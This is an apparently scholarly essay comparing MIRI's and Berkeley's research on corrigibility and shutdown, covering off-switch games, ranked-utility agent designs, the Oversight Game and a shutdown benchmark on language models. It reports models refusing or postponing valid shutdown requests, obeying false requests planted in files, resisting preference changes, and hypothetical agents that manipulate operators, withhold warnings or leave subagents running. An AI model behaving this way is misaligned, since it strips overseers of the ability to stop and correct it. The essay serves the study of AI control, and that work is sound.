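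The one-round game has no successors, but a small extension suggests how the robot would treat them. Suppose the first hotel assistant builds a copy to make another booking and can give up c units of value to make it ask Alice. A copy that asks is worth 18 − 26ε, and one that books on its own is worth 10. The assistant therefore makes the copy ask if c is less than 8 − 26ε, which is 5.4 when Alice errs one time in ten. This is better than the 2015 design, which would not give up even 0.1. But the assistant makes its copy only as obedient as it thinks worthwhile, so it gives up nothing if it wrongly believes that bookings never do harm.

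A robot can always switch itself off for a utility of 0, so if its beliefs are correct, its best choice is never worth less than that. This guarantee fails when its beliefs are wrong. Carey's robot with a sign error, for example, resisted shutdown and gave the game a negative value. A wrong belief can also make a robot too passive. If the assistant confuses the good range of hotels with the bad one and overestimates Alice's error rate, it switches itself off when she would have wanted a booking.

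The indifferent agent's obedience is the only safeguard in the table that holds under both a wrong goal and an unreliable human, but only the robot with correct beliefs is guaranteed to benefit people. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that neither property implies the other. In one case, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything. An agent that always asks permission meets the single-round desiderata and still does harm. In another case, an agent disables its off switch and does something slightly useful, so people benefit but have no control over it.

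### Five ranked components

Nayebi's own design uses the 2015 list as its target and the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues as its setting. The agent can also send the human a message. Its utility has five components, in order of priority:

1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
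3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty equal to the average change in a set of other utilities, compared with doing nothing.
5. *Usefulness*: the value of the task, which lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these. Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights, from largest to smallest, and m for the smallest impact above zero that the agent can cause. Nayebi requires

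α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > 2Bα₅/m.

These gaps prevent a lower component from outweighing a higher one. In the hotel example, no booking is worth more than 60 or less than −60, so B is 60. If m is 1, the weights 243, 123, 122, 121 and 1 are large enough. Waiting instead of booking raises the deference component from −243 to 243, a gain of 486. Booking without asking could at most turn a lie into the truth (244), remove the largest possible impact (121) and replace the worst outcome with the best (120). These gains total 485, so the agent always waits. The weights grow quickly if small impacts count; if m is 0.01, α₄ must be more than 12,000.

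Nayebi proves that every optimal agent of this kind waits for permission, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, has no measured impact and is otherwise as useful as possible. In a single round, if the learned components or the planning have small errors, the failure rate is at most proportional to those errors. By Carey and Everitt's theorem, the agent is then beneficial if the human is vigilant and the agent is cautious.

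The design has the same moves as the off-switch game but gives the agent a different reason to defer. The agent gets utility for asking Alice, so it would ask even if she answered at random. Unlike the assistance robot, it therefore still defers when its estimate of what she wants is mistaken. But it also asks when her answer is likely to make things worse.

### Is the design complete?

In a workshop version from February 2026, Nayebi calls this the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", but adds that it is not a ready-made solution for current language models. The theorem shows that a ranking can make asking permission more important than any task, but the claim of completeness is too strong, even for the off-switch game.

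Some of the desiderata hold by assumption. Once the agent waits, the rules of the game ensure that an order to shut down is carried out, so the theorem proves that the agent asks but not that it would obey. In the version with many rounds, successors are obedient because Nayebi defines the action that creates them as passing on all five components. That is a reasonable engineering rule, but it does not cover an agent that builds a successor in another way, such as by writing a program and getting someone else to run it.

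The agent can also have an incentive to prevent the order from being given. The switch-access component depends on whether the switch works, not on whether anybody wants to use it. After meeting its other requirements, the agent chooses between silence and any true message, according to which has the highest expected value for its task. If its task utility counts only painted walls, it has a reason not to mention the poisonous fumes. Nayebi replies that the low-impact component blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes.

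Whether it does depends on which other utilities the component includes. The workshop version suggests two, which measure whether a shutdown is still possible and whether the agent's values are unchanged. The agent could poison its owners' air without affecting either. A broader set could include the air and the walls, but then ordinary painting might also have an impact. The proof assumes that the agent can always find a true message with no impact. If the job itself has an impact, an agent that ranks low impact above usefulness may prefer whatever true message persuades its owners to refuse.

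Another difficulty comes from Nayebi's own proof that no single reward can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment where the agent can rewire its reward to a very high constant. Nayebi says the weight gaps avoid this problem, but a weighted sum is still a single number. If the agent could replace that sum with a large enough constant, the same proof would apply. The design instead avoids the problem by fixing the agent's values so that the agent can't rewire them.

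### Guarantees over many rounds

The theorem for many rounds has much stricter conditions. An agent that earns utility for asking in every round loses future utility if a refusal shuts it down, because it can no longer ask. The utility for asking therefore recreates the gap it was supposed to remove between the value of running and the value of being off. That gap gave the coffee robot its reason to resist.

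The proof deals with this by making the future count for very little. It requires the margin by which each safety component prevails to be larger than

2Mγ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest reward possible in one round. The low-impact component's margin can't exceed its weight, α₄. M is more than 4α₄, since it includes α₄ and three larger weights. The condition therefore requires α₄ to exceed 8α₄γ / (1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. (The appendix gives a limit of 1/3 and suggests clipping rewards above it, but does not show how this would reduce future rewards without also reducing the margins.) At 1/9, the whole future counts for only an eighth as much as the present round. Agents that care so little about the future also have the least reason to resist shutdown.

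A low discount factor γ also weakens the theorem's bound on the probability of failure. The bound multiplies the agent's errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. If γ is 1/9 or less, this factor is more than 435 million after ten rounds, so the bound is useful only if the errors are almost zero.

The guarantee of benefit is even weaker. It applies only if the agent's expected usefulness in every safe round is at least B, which is also the maximum possible usefulness. Expected usefulness must therefore equal B, and the formula then allows no error. Nayebi also models the gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds, the theorem limits the probability that the meter passes 0.9 to about 96%, a very weak bound. Better proofs might improve these figures, but we can conclude little about agents that plan ahead from the current results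 over many rounds.

Nayebi also asks whether anybody could check an agent after an attacker had changed its values. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). Nayebi shows that sampling makes it feasible to check a limited number of steps. However, an agent passes the test in the proof if its estimated rate of violations is below one quarter, while the definition of safety requires a rate of zero, so an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass.

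### A game without uncertain preferences

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) keeps the repeated interaction between an agent and a human but drops the agent's uncertainty about what the human wants. It starts with a trained agent that cannot be changed and adds a layer that decides when to consult the human. At each step, the agent proposes an action. The layer chooses to *play* or *ask*, and the human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. If the layer asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

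The main guarantee applies to *Markov potential games*, which are games where one shared function, Φ, records what each player gains by changing its own behaviour. The value of the game to each player is then

AI's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

Human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's policy.

Overman and Bayati also assume that the human's separate term does not fall when the AI stops asking in some state, which they call the *ask-burden assumption*. Suppose the AI gains 3 by switching from asking to playing. Its separate term has not changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. The human also gains 3 from Φ, and the human's separate term has not fallen, so the human gains at least 3 in total. More generally, if the AI does better by acting alone in a given state, the human does no worse. Without the ask-burden assumption, the human's separate term could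 fall by 5 in this example, leaving the human 2 worse off.

Giving the players the same reward is the simplest way to satisfy both conditions, and Overman and Bayati point out that the guarantee is then true by definition. If each player's reward may differ from a common one by up to κ, the human's loss is at most 4κ / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 400κ, so small differences in reward could permit large losses over time.

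In Overman and Bayati's experiments, the shared reward includes a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any pair of policies is completely safe, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the penalty alone while staying safe. But an unsafe pair can be stable too. Suppose the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If the AI acts without asking and the human doesn't oversee, they get −50. If only the AI switches to asking, or only the human switches to overseeing, the action still goes ahead and they get −50.1. They would get −0.2 if both switched, but neither has a reason to switch alone.

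The players did find the safe solution in a small grid where lava blocked the trained agent's usual route. Both began by intervening about half the time, which gave them chances to learn that asking and overseeing worked well together. The rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and both ended up intervening about 28% of the time. The human corrected the agent by choosing at random among the safe actions, so the human needed to recognise danger but not to know the best route. Overman and Bayati also tested the method on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock, with language models playing both the AI and the human. They leave tests with real people to future work.

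By the standard of the 2015 list, this game gives people little control, because a human who chooses to oversee cannot stop the AI if it plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent ask voluntarily when forced intervention is impossible or too expensive. The agent asks because the designers listed certain actions as unsafe, so errors in that list matter as much as errors in a prior. If the designers leave lava off the list, asking and overseeing lower the reward by 0.2 and prevent no penalty, and both players learn to let the agent walk into the lava.

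## What each tradition counts as progress

The two traditions disagree about shutdown partly because they want different things from research on it. Researchers in the game tradition would count Overman and Bayati's proof, with its stated conditions and working algorithm, as progress. Anyone applying the 2015 list of requirements would object that people still can't stop the agent when it chooses to act alone.

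### Agents with no reason to resist

Soares and colleagues presented designs they knew would fail, hoping the designs would fail "in enlightening ways". They thought it unwise to build a system that has incentives to resist its makers but can't act on them, and wanted one that "never experiences such incentives in the first place". By this standard, explaining precisely why a design fails counts as progress, while making the shutdown button harder to disable does not. Theorem 6, for example, shows that the problem with unstoppable helpers comes from the correction term itself, so making U_S harsher will not help.

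In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues require a solution to work for systems much more capable than today's. They therefore reject any solution that depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not thinking of some strategy. They have in mind guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." Holtman's signed permission messages would not meet this standard.

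This explains why MIRI studied idealised agents that always find their best action. Taylor and colleagues note that only a lack of resources keeps many current systems from pushing their objectives to extremes, and that designers can rely on this less as systems improve. A model that leaves out an agent's limits shows what the agent's goals would lead it to do without them. But Taylor and colleagues also call a solution unsatisfactory if it works in theory but takes too much computation to be practical.

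MIRI's researchers give another defence of simple models in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't expect real AIs to have utility functions that programmers can set as they please. They compare their models to physics exercises about a perfect sphere rolling down a smooth slope without air resistance. They argue that someone who can't solve that exercise will have more trouble with a real ball.

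The strict standard also explains MIRI's reservations about uncertainty. Taylor and colleagues accept that a system might treat its operators carefully if it believed only they knew the right objective, and that this caution could counteract the usual incentives. They add that this "is not the same as eliminating those incentives", and that the incentives would return at once if the system became confident of something false.

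### A research plan with Russell in charge

*Corrigibility in AI systems*, a funding proposal on MIRI's site, sets out a schedule for pursuing these aims. Stuart Russell was its principal investigator, and Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI was to spend a tenth of his time on the project. They asked for $200,000 over two years, mostly to pay a postdoctoral researcher, and planned the work in three phases.

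The first phase was a new kind of model. Standard models treat an agent as separate from its environment, connected to it only by fixed inputs and outputs. Russell and LaVictoire wanted to put the agent's hardware, its operators and the source of its rewards inside the environment, where the agent could interfere with them. In one of their examples, an automated scientist spread over many computers shuts down on command but leaves subagents running the laboratories.

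In the second phase, they planned to prove when corrigible behaviour is possible and when it isn't. A proof of impossibility would have counted as a result. In the third, they would write software, including at least one corrigible and one incorrigible agent in a limited setting by winter 2016. A method that would work for many kinds of AI system was a "stretch goal", because it wasn't clear that such a method could exist even in principle.

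The proposal also requires more than good values. In one example, a robot that has learned to care about relieving human suffering ignores its operators' latest command and travels to a distant humanitarian crisis. Russell and LaVictoire call this laudable in one sense but "surely not corrigible". They also wanted the agent to check that a command came from an authorised operator and that nobody had forced the operator to give it.

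### A reason to defer

The same proposal contains the idea behind the off-switch game, which is that a human pressing the button is evidence against the agent's utility function. Russell and LaVictoire therefore suggested that an agent which maximises a human's utility without knowing what that utility is "may exhibit corrigible behavior in the desired sense". They planned to prove or refute this both when the human is part of the environment and when the human is a second player.

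"The Off-Switch Game" suggests that this distinction matters less than it seems, because the robot can gain by deferring to anyone whose answers are informative enough, whether or not that person plans strategically.

Russell calls the game tradition's larger aim "provably beneficial" AI. The researcher writes down what the robot knows and what it is trying to achieve, solves the game by standard methods, and checks whether the robot defers. A positive Δ counts as a success because nobody added a term to the robot's utility function to produce it. The next step is to find the conditions under which Δ stays positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also measured how useful the robot was to the human, and rejected extra uncertainty that made the robot more deferential but less useful.

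Solving larger games also counts as progress. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors presented AssistanceZero, which plays an assistance game set in the block-building video game Minecraft. The human has a building in mind, and the assistant has to work out which one from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its network also predicts the human's actions and goal. AssistanceZero outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning, and people who worked with it needed fewer actions to finish their buildings.

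This is an advance on the paperclip example, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could solve by hand. It answers the complaint that assistance games are too hard to compute in any setting of interest. But the experiment measured help with building, so it provides no evidence about whether a capable assistant would accept being switched off. For MIRI's researchers, a solution scales if it would still hold when the agent became much better at finding ways around it, and an algorithm that can handle an enormous number of goals may still fail that test.

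### Counterexamples and assumptions

Soares and colleagues concluded from the coin toss alone that their design violated the bans on causing and preventing a press of the shutdown button. They didn't ask how often an agent would have the chance to build such an arm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, by contrast, used cases like the toddler in the self-driving car, whom the car has reason to ignore, to work out how reliable a human must be before the robot defers.

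Both responses make sense for their cases. An agent that gains from a flaw in its utility function will look for chances to exploit it, so a rare opportunity can become a common one. The car's planning, however good, does not make a toddler's bad judgement more common. The distinction no longer holds if the robot can affect how reliable or informed the human is, as could happen in the games of Garber and colleagues.

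Simplifying assumptions also affect the two groups' results differently. Soares and colleagues assumed that programmers already have a good U_S. This makes the designer's task easier, so failing even under that assumption is more discouraging. The off-switch game also simplifies the task, by assuming a rational human, but its result is a success that may not hold when people make mistakes.

But Soares and colleagues also assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, which could make the task harder than necessary. If developers can build useful agents that don't maximise anything so consistently, the failures of 2015 may not apply to those agents. Thornley's design depends on this possibility, since his agent doesn't rank every pair of lives. The physics comparison has the same weakness, because real complications sometimes help. A block that slides down a gentle slope without friction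 may stay where it is when there is friction. Similarly, the robot in the painting example left the door alone when it would lose enough by locking it. MIRI would answer that more capable agents find ways to interfere that lose them less, so such losses become less of a deterrent.

### What the failed attempts show

In 2025, MIRI's researchers used their failures as evidence that alignment is hard. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes workshops where mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, tried to design an AI that would let people switch its goal with a button, but nobody found a really good idea. MIRI's researchers argue that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix its mistakes, they might have expected to find a simple version of it in a toy model. They think difficulties in toy models suggest similar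 difficulties in reality, where the extra complications "don't make the problem easier".

MIRI's researchers also offer an explanation for the failures. An AI that solves hard problems has to find strategies its programmers didn't think of and get around obstacles. The researchers expect an AI that thinks this way to find ways around its programmers' safeguards too, and they call corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason. They conclude that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible is likely to damage one or both properties.

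The post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* brought this argument to the forum LessWrong in September 2025. Its author recalled a sentence in an earlier draft of the supplement that gave the "technical intuitions" gained from this work as the real reason for MIRI's strong confidence, and thought it should have been in the book itself. The author accepted that outsiders might reasonably not share these intuitions, but argued that they didn't need MIRI's level of confidence to oppose building superintelligence now.

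How strongly the failures count against a simple solution depends on how likely the workshops were to find one if it existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 50% estimate that a simple solution exists. If the workshops had a 30% chance of finding it, their failure should lower that estimate to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. If they had a 90% chance, it should fall to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. MIRI's researchers say that there is more left to explore and that humanity has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. That makes the smaller change more reasonable for anyone who knows only that the workshops failed.

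MIRI's researchers rely more on the pattern of failures than on their number. They report that clever proposals kept turning out to be equivalent to an AI that believes nobody can press the button. Such an AI has a reason to frighten its users after every setback. This does not describe every later design, since the corrections of Holtman and of Armstrong and O'Rourke don't compensate the agent for earlier bad luck. But as in the 2015 design, an agent with the full correction gives no weight to what happens after the switch. This supports the narrower conclusion that it is hard to make an agent both indifferent to its button and careful to preserve it.

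Some readers of the post objected to the theory behind the models, expected-utility maximisation. They pointed out that animals, people, companies and language models all depart from it, and that it ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Others replied that it is still the best available theory of rational agents and has been very useful in economics. The critics answered that the lack of a better theory doesn't make one with a poor record reliable. They have the stronger case about how existing systems behave. It is harder to tell whether training for greater competence pushes systems towards consistent maximisation, as Omohundro predicted, and the failed designs provide no evidence about that.

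Another objection concerns predictions. MIRI's researchers cite a 2024 experiment in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and say that informed people had expected this since the 2000s. One reader replied that later work found models of similar ability that didn't behave this way, and said capability explained little of the difference. The same reader quoted an Arbital entry about an AI that knows it is an AI, that it runs on computers and that programmers surround it. The entry says designers should expect such an AI to start looking for ways to prevent its shutdown, and need a solution by then. Current models seem to know all these things, yet they don't routinely try to stop companies from retiring them.

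Defenders of MIRI's view replied that a model might know that an attempt to escape would fail, or might behave well in tests because it recognises them. Both are possible, but they make the prediction harder to test, since either resistance or compliance could then fit it. The objection counts against the claim that resistance appears as soon as a system understands its own situation, but it is weaker evidence about systems that could resist successfully.

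Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only target to avoid conflict between corrigibility and other goals. Introducing an interview with Harms recorded in October 2025, Robert Wiblin reports that essentially no empirical work has followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. The proposal therefore doesn't yet show whether the difficulty comes from corrigibility itself or from combining it with other goals.

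### Shutdown tests on language models

Tests can at least show whether existing models stop when told. The newest large test is *ShutdownMod*, by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026). It takes a recording of an AI agent working on a software task, cuts it off at some point, inserts a request to shut down, and tests what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator.

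Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources: the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, which consists of real developers' sessions. They inserted six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

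Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the two benchmarks without a trusted operator or signature check. In a third test, they hid a false shutdown request in a file or query result that the model would read during its task, and the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored or refused, with signature check | Ignored or refused, without it | False requests obeyed, out of 32 |
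|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored or refused nearly a quarter of unsigned requests but none of the requests it could check. For this model, counting refusals alone would have made caution about the source look like resistance to shutdown. Gemini has the opposite problem, since it rarely resists but will also stop for almost anyone. Russell and LaVictoire's demand for authenticated commands therefore matters in practice. The 2015 model treats every button press alike, so it can't represent the difference between authenticated and unauthenticated requests. In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to defer only if a request carries information about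 what its human wants, which would exclude text planted in a spreadsheet.

Doubt about the source doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of them came after the model had verified that the signature was valid. In one benchmark trial, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". This plainly violates the 2015 list. In the game tradition, it matters whether the operator knew about the finished fix when giving the order, and how much harm a short delay would do. The benchmark doesn't measure how much the operator benefits, so it can't show whether Kimi's choice was good.

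Models complied most often when they were told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. The coffee argument would predict this, since a model has little to gain by continuing a cancelled task. The result also fits the game account, because the model learns from the message what people now want. Warning a model that it had nearly used up its text budget sometimes made it less likely to comply. When told to stop for this reason, Kimi wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Such explanations are only suggestive, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons don't establish its motives.

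The low rates on SWE-chat also bear on the worry that models behave well only in obvious tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript was a test. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The SWE-chat figure is close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use, and four of the seven models never failed to comply on SWE-chat. The judges may not notice the same clues as the models under test, but the result makes it less likely that good behaviour depends entirely on recognising a test.

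These numbers are still far from enough for someone who wants a guarantee. A model that ignored 0.3% of valid requests would ignore about 30 out of 10,000. A model that fails once in 3,000 trials on average would still get a perfect score on a 3,000-trial test 37% of the time, if the trials were independent.

The test also covers only the first of the five desiderata, shutting down when told. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. The prompt also gave the models their goals, so the results provide little evidence about a model that had acquired a harmful goal during training. To test whether an agent would prevent its own shutdown, Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where the agent can tamper with it. Schlatter and colleagues did this in their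 experiment with maths problems, and their three most capable models resisted far more often than any model in Biyani and colleagues' test.

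## How far the two traditions engaged each other

MIRI and Russell's group both worked in Berkeley on a problem they both called corrigibility. They planned research together, met, and criticised each other's ideas, although their best-known papers contain only a few sentences about each other's work. They were much slower to answer criticism than to make it, and Russell's most direct answer appeared seven years after the original objection.

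### An objection made in advance

MIRI released *Corrigibility* before the off-switch game was published, but the game's central idea, making an agent uncertain about its utility function, was already under discussion. In their introduction, Soares and colleagues list this idea, along with penalising deception, among simple proposals that they call "easily seen to be unsatisfactory". They argue that an uncertain agent would still resist any correction of the rule it uses to learn its goal, and they doubt that either proposal would lead to a general understanding of corrigibility.

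Soares and colleagues gave the argument against uncertainty two short paragraphs and no theorem, and most of their paper is about fixed payoffs and utility indifference. Yet on the same page they wrote that they would ideally like a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", and that nobody was close to formalising this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later described their own robot in similar terms, writing that the key difference from the 2015 design was that their robot "knows that its estimate of utility may be incorrect".

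Both groups wanted a machine that allows for its own mistakes, but they focused on different mistakes. The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain what an action is worth, but it is sure of its model of how a person's choices reveal that worth. Soares and colleagues expected errors in that model.

MIRI was willing to study the idea with Russell even though its own paper had dismissed it. Russell and LaVictoire's funding proposal included a plan to test it. This is some of the best evidence that the two groups took each other seriously.

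### A talk at MIRI's offices

In 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, held the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, with talks and workshops at MIRI's offices. Its stated aim was to encourage conversation between people with different approaches. For the week on specifying preferences, MIRI scheduled a talk by Hadfield-Menell on 8 June about the off switch and agents that are corrigible but still useful. The off-switch paper appeared online about five months later.

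On one slide, Hadfield-Menell claims that the robot's uncertainty "leads to corrigibility", a claim the 2015 paper had rejected. The slide's labels relate the strength of the robot's incentives to the spread of its prior and to how much the human wants a shutdown.

The talk's abstract, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, defines a corrigible agent as one that "accepts or assists in outside correction for its objectives". Soares and colleagues used nearly the same wording, describing an agent that "tolerates or assists" correction. According to the abstract, a corrigible agent must at least let the programmers turn it off. The agent should also be "functional", or able to do non-trivial tasks, which resembles the 2015 requirement that an agent otherwise pursue its normal goal.

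### How the off-switch paper described its predecessor

The paper itself used a narrower definition. In the version published in 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that Soares and colleagues use "corrigible" for agents that allow themselves to be switched off. This leaves out what Soares and colleagues had asked for on manipulation, broken safety measures and successor agents, so the off-switch game looks like a test of corrigibility as a whole when it covers only part of it.

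Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues in three places. In the introduction, they call their model "similar in spirit" to the shutdown problem. They summarise the earlier result as showing that a robot can at best be made indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In their review of related work, they credit the paper with showing that indifference is one way to create corrigible agents, and with a general method for achieving it.

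That credit is too generous, because Soares and colleagues had concluded that indifference was not a satisfactory solution and said in their abstract that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all their requirements. The introduction's "at best" is more accurate, but it still omits the arm that presses the button after a bad coin toss and the helper that nobody can stop. A reader who knew the 2015 paper only from these descriptions would think that its method worked and that the off-switch game merely offered a more natural one.

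The third passage compares the 2015 result with a robot whose human decides at random. This comparison is more perceptive, because a button press is uninformative in both models. But the 2015 agent is indifferent only because of its correction term, without which it would have a reason to resist even a random press.

None of these passages answers the 2015 objection to uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come closest in their conclusion, where they raise misspecification and other sources of information as open problems. People at MIRI, or funded by it, developed both points into their main criticisms of the approach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed these weak points themselves but did not connect them with what Soares and colleagues had written.

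### Criticism from MIRI's side

MIRI's 2016 research agenda had already expressed brief reservations about relying on uncertainty. Two longer responses followed in 2017.

Tobias Wängberg and Mikael Böörs were at Linköping University in Sweden, and their three co-authors were at the Australian National University. None gave MIRI as an affiliation, but the paper "grew out of a MIRIx workshop", one of the locally organised meetings that MIRI supported. Wängberg and colleagues call the off-switch paper "seminal" and set out to generalise it. They also list four proposed solutions to the corrigibility problem:

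- indifference to whether people intervene
- ignorance, where the agent cannot learn that a shutdown is possible
- "suicidality", where the agent prefers to be shut down
- uncertainty about the utility function.

In this list, the two traditions' designs appear as alternative solutions to the same problem. Wängberg and colleagues chose to work on uncertainty and did not address Soares and colleagues' objection to it.

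Carey's paper is the nearest thing to a formal reply from MIRI to the Berkeley work. MIRI funded it, and Carey thanked Soares and Matt Graves for comments on drafts. For each requirement in the 2015 paper, he named a game in which his faulty robots violated it. He was more conciliatory than Soares and colleagues had been. He built his games by modifying a Berkeley model and accepted that the theorems about deference hold for a robot free of errors, but he objected that they are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He ended by saying that his proposed shutdown module could probably fit within CIRL.

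Yudkowsky's argument about fully updated deference appeared in an entry on the wiki Arbital that describes the state of research "as of 2017". Scott Alexander later presented the entry as MIRI's response to CHAI, but the argument looks more like a finding from MIRI's own research that also applied to Berkeley's proposal. According to the entry, somebody first noticed the problem while analysing "historical-fact shutdown", a possible alternative to utility indifference. The entry mentions inverse reinforcement learning once, as one way to link an AI's goal to human behaviour, and does not name the off-switch game or discuss its theorems.

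The entry also shows that opinion at MIRI had softened. By 2017, Arbital described uncertainty about the utility function as necessary but not sufficient, whereas MIRI had treated it in 2015 as a simple idea that would not work. An AI that considers only one utility function possible cannot represent the idea that people guessed the wrong one, so any AI that accepts correction for that reason needs some uncertainty.

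Other MIRI writing on related questions also appeared informally. In *Alternate Alignment Ideas*, a MIRI researcher posting as abramdemski (2019) collected posts on what it means for a system to be helpful to a human, including three called "Stable Pointers to Value". The question of what it means to be helpful could have come from a paper on assistance games, but he described the posts as "brainstorming".

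### Replies from Berkeley

Russell broadly treated MIRI as an ally. In his January 2017 slides, he called for AI research to turn towards provably beneficial systems and, under CHAI's name, listed MIRI among other organisations he associated with this aim.

Hadfield-Menell discussed the subject in several interviews. One podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also helped fund the off-switch paper, lists corrigibility and obedience among its topics. In a second interview with the institute, he compared CIRL with other approaches to alignment.

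In 2021 he told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. He said that building current AI systems as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for systems that could pose such a risk. He valued the games as a way to identify which problems to work on, and said they could suggest "desiderata" for safe interaction with advanced systems but not a method for achieving them. This claim is much more modest than the one on his 2016 slide and is compatible with much of Carey's criticism.

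Russell replied directly to Yudkowsky's argument in October 2022, after Alexander had written about it. Alexander said he had long struggled to understand the Arbital entry and hoped his post would start a debate. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, each thought the other had missed the point. Russell wrote that MIRI's argument "simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal". Yudkowsky wrote that even if the proposal succeeded, it would have solved "the problem of an aligned Sovereign instead". Alexander defines a *Sovereign* as an AI so good that people never want to stop or redirect it.

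The exchange led Yudkowsky to narrow one claim. Alexander had written, quoting Yudkowsky, that nobody knows how to tell a modern AI to pursue a chosen goal. Russell pointed out that AlphaZero searches through moves in the old-fashioned way. Yudkowsky answered "Fair enough" and agreed that people can train systems that appear to pursue simple goals in an artificial environment such as a game. He still thought nobody could make such a system pursue actual paperclips in the outside world rather than webcam images of them.

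Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky changed his position on shutdown. Russell restated the result of the off-switch game but left out its condition that the human be reliable enough. Yudkowsky didn't mention the condition in the published exchange either, although they would have agreed that the robot stops deferring when the human isn't reliable enough.

Other people continued the argument in a forum discussion, where the commenter Skade wrote that a CIRL agent accepts corrections while it has less common sense than people do, but stops once it is about as intelligent as a very smart human. Skade was answering someone who cared mainly about AI systems around human level or somewhat above it, for "bootstrapping" reasons, presumably because people could use such systems to help make later ones safe. They disagreed about how capable a robot can become before it stops deferring, which is a more useful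 question than whether it would defer forever.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Much of the careful comparison came from outside MIRI and CHAI. The reading for the University of Cambridge talk *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*, part of a series on engineering safe AI, included both the off-switch paper and the 2015 paper. According to the talk's listing, there is disagreement about whether inverse reinforcement learning can guarantee corrigibility in all cases. In Amsterdam, Nalisnick taught the two papers in one lecture, followed by *Human Control*.

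The most thorough comparison is Carey and Everitt's *Human Control*, which tests indifference and CIRL against the same definitions. Both had already taken part in the dispute, Carey as the author of the critique that MIRI funded and Everitt as one of Wängberg's co-authors. Nayebi's later design also draws on both traditions.

### Why there was so little direct debate

The published record strongly supports the explanation that the groups used the same word for different problems. Carey wrote that Soares and colleagues "seem to want" a shutdown button as a last resort, for a system that has already ignored its programmers and may be malfunctioning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot that reasons correctly about its uncertainty should let a person decide. Somebody can solve the second problem without making progress on the first, which is roughly what Yudkowsky told Russell.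 But this explains why the two men talked past each other in 2022 better than it explains why they didn't have the conversation earlier, since researchers who notice that they mean different things by a word usually have a reason to say so.

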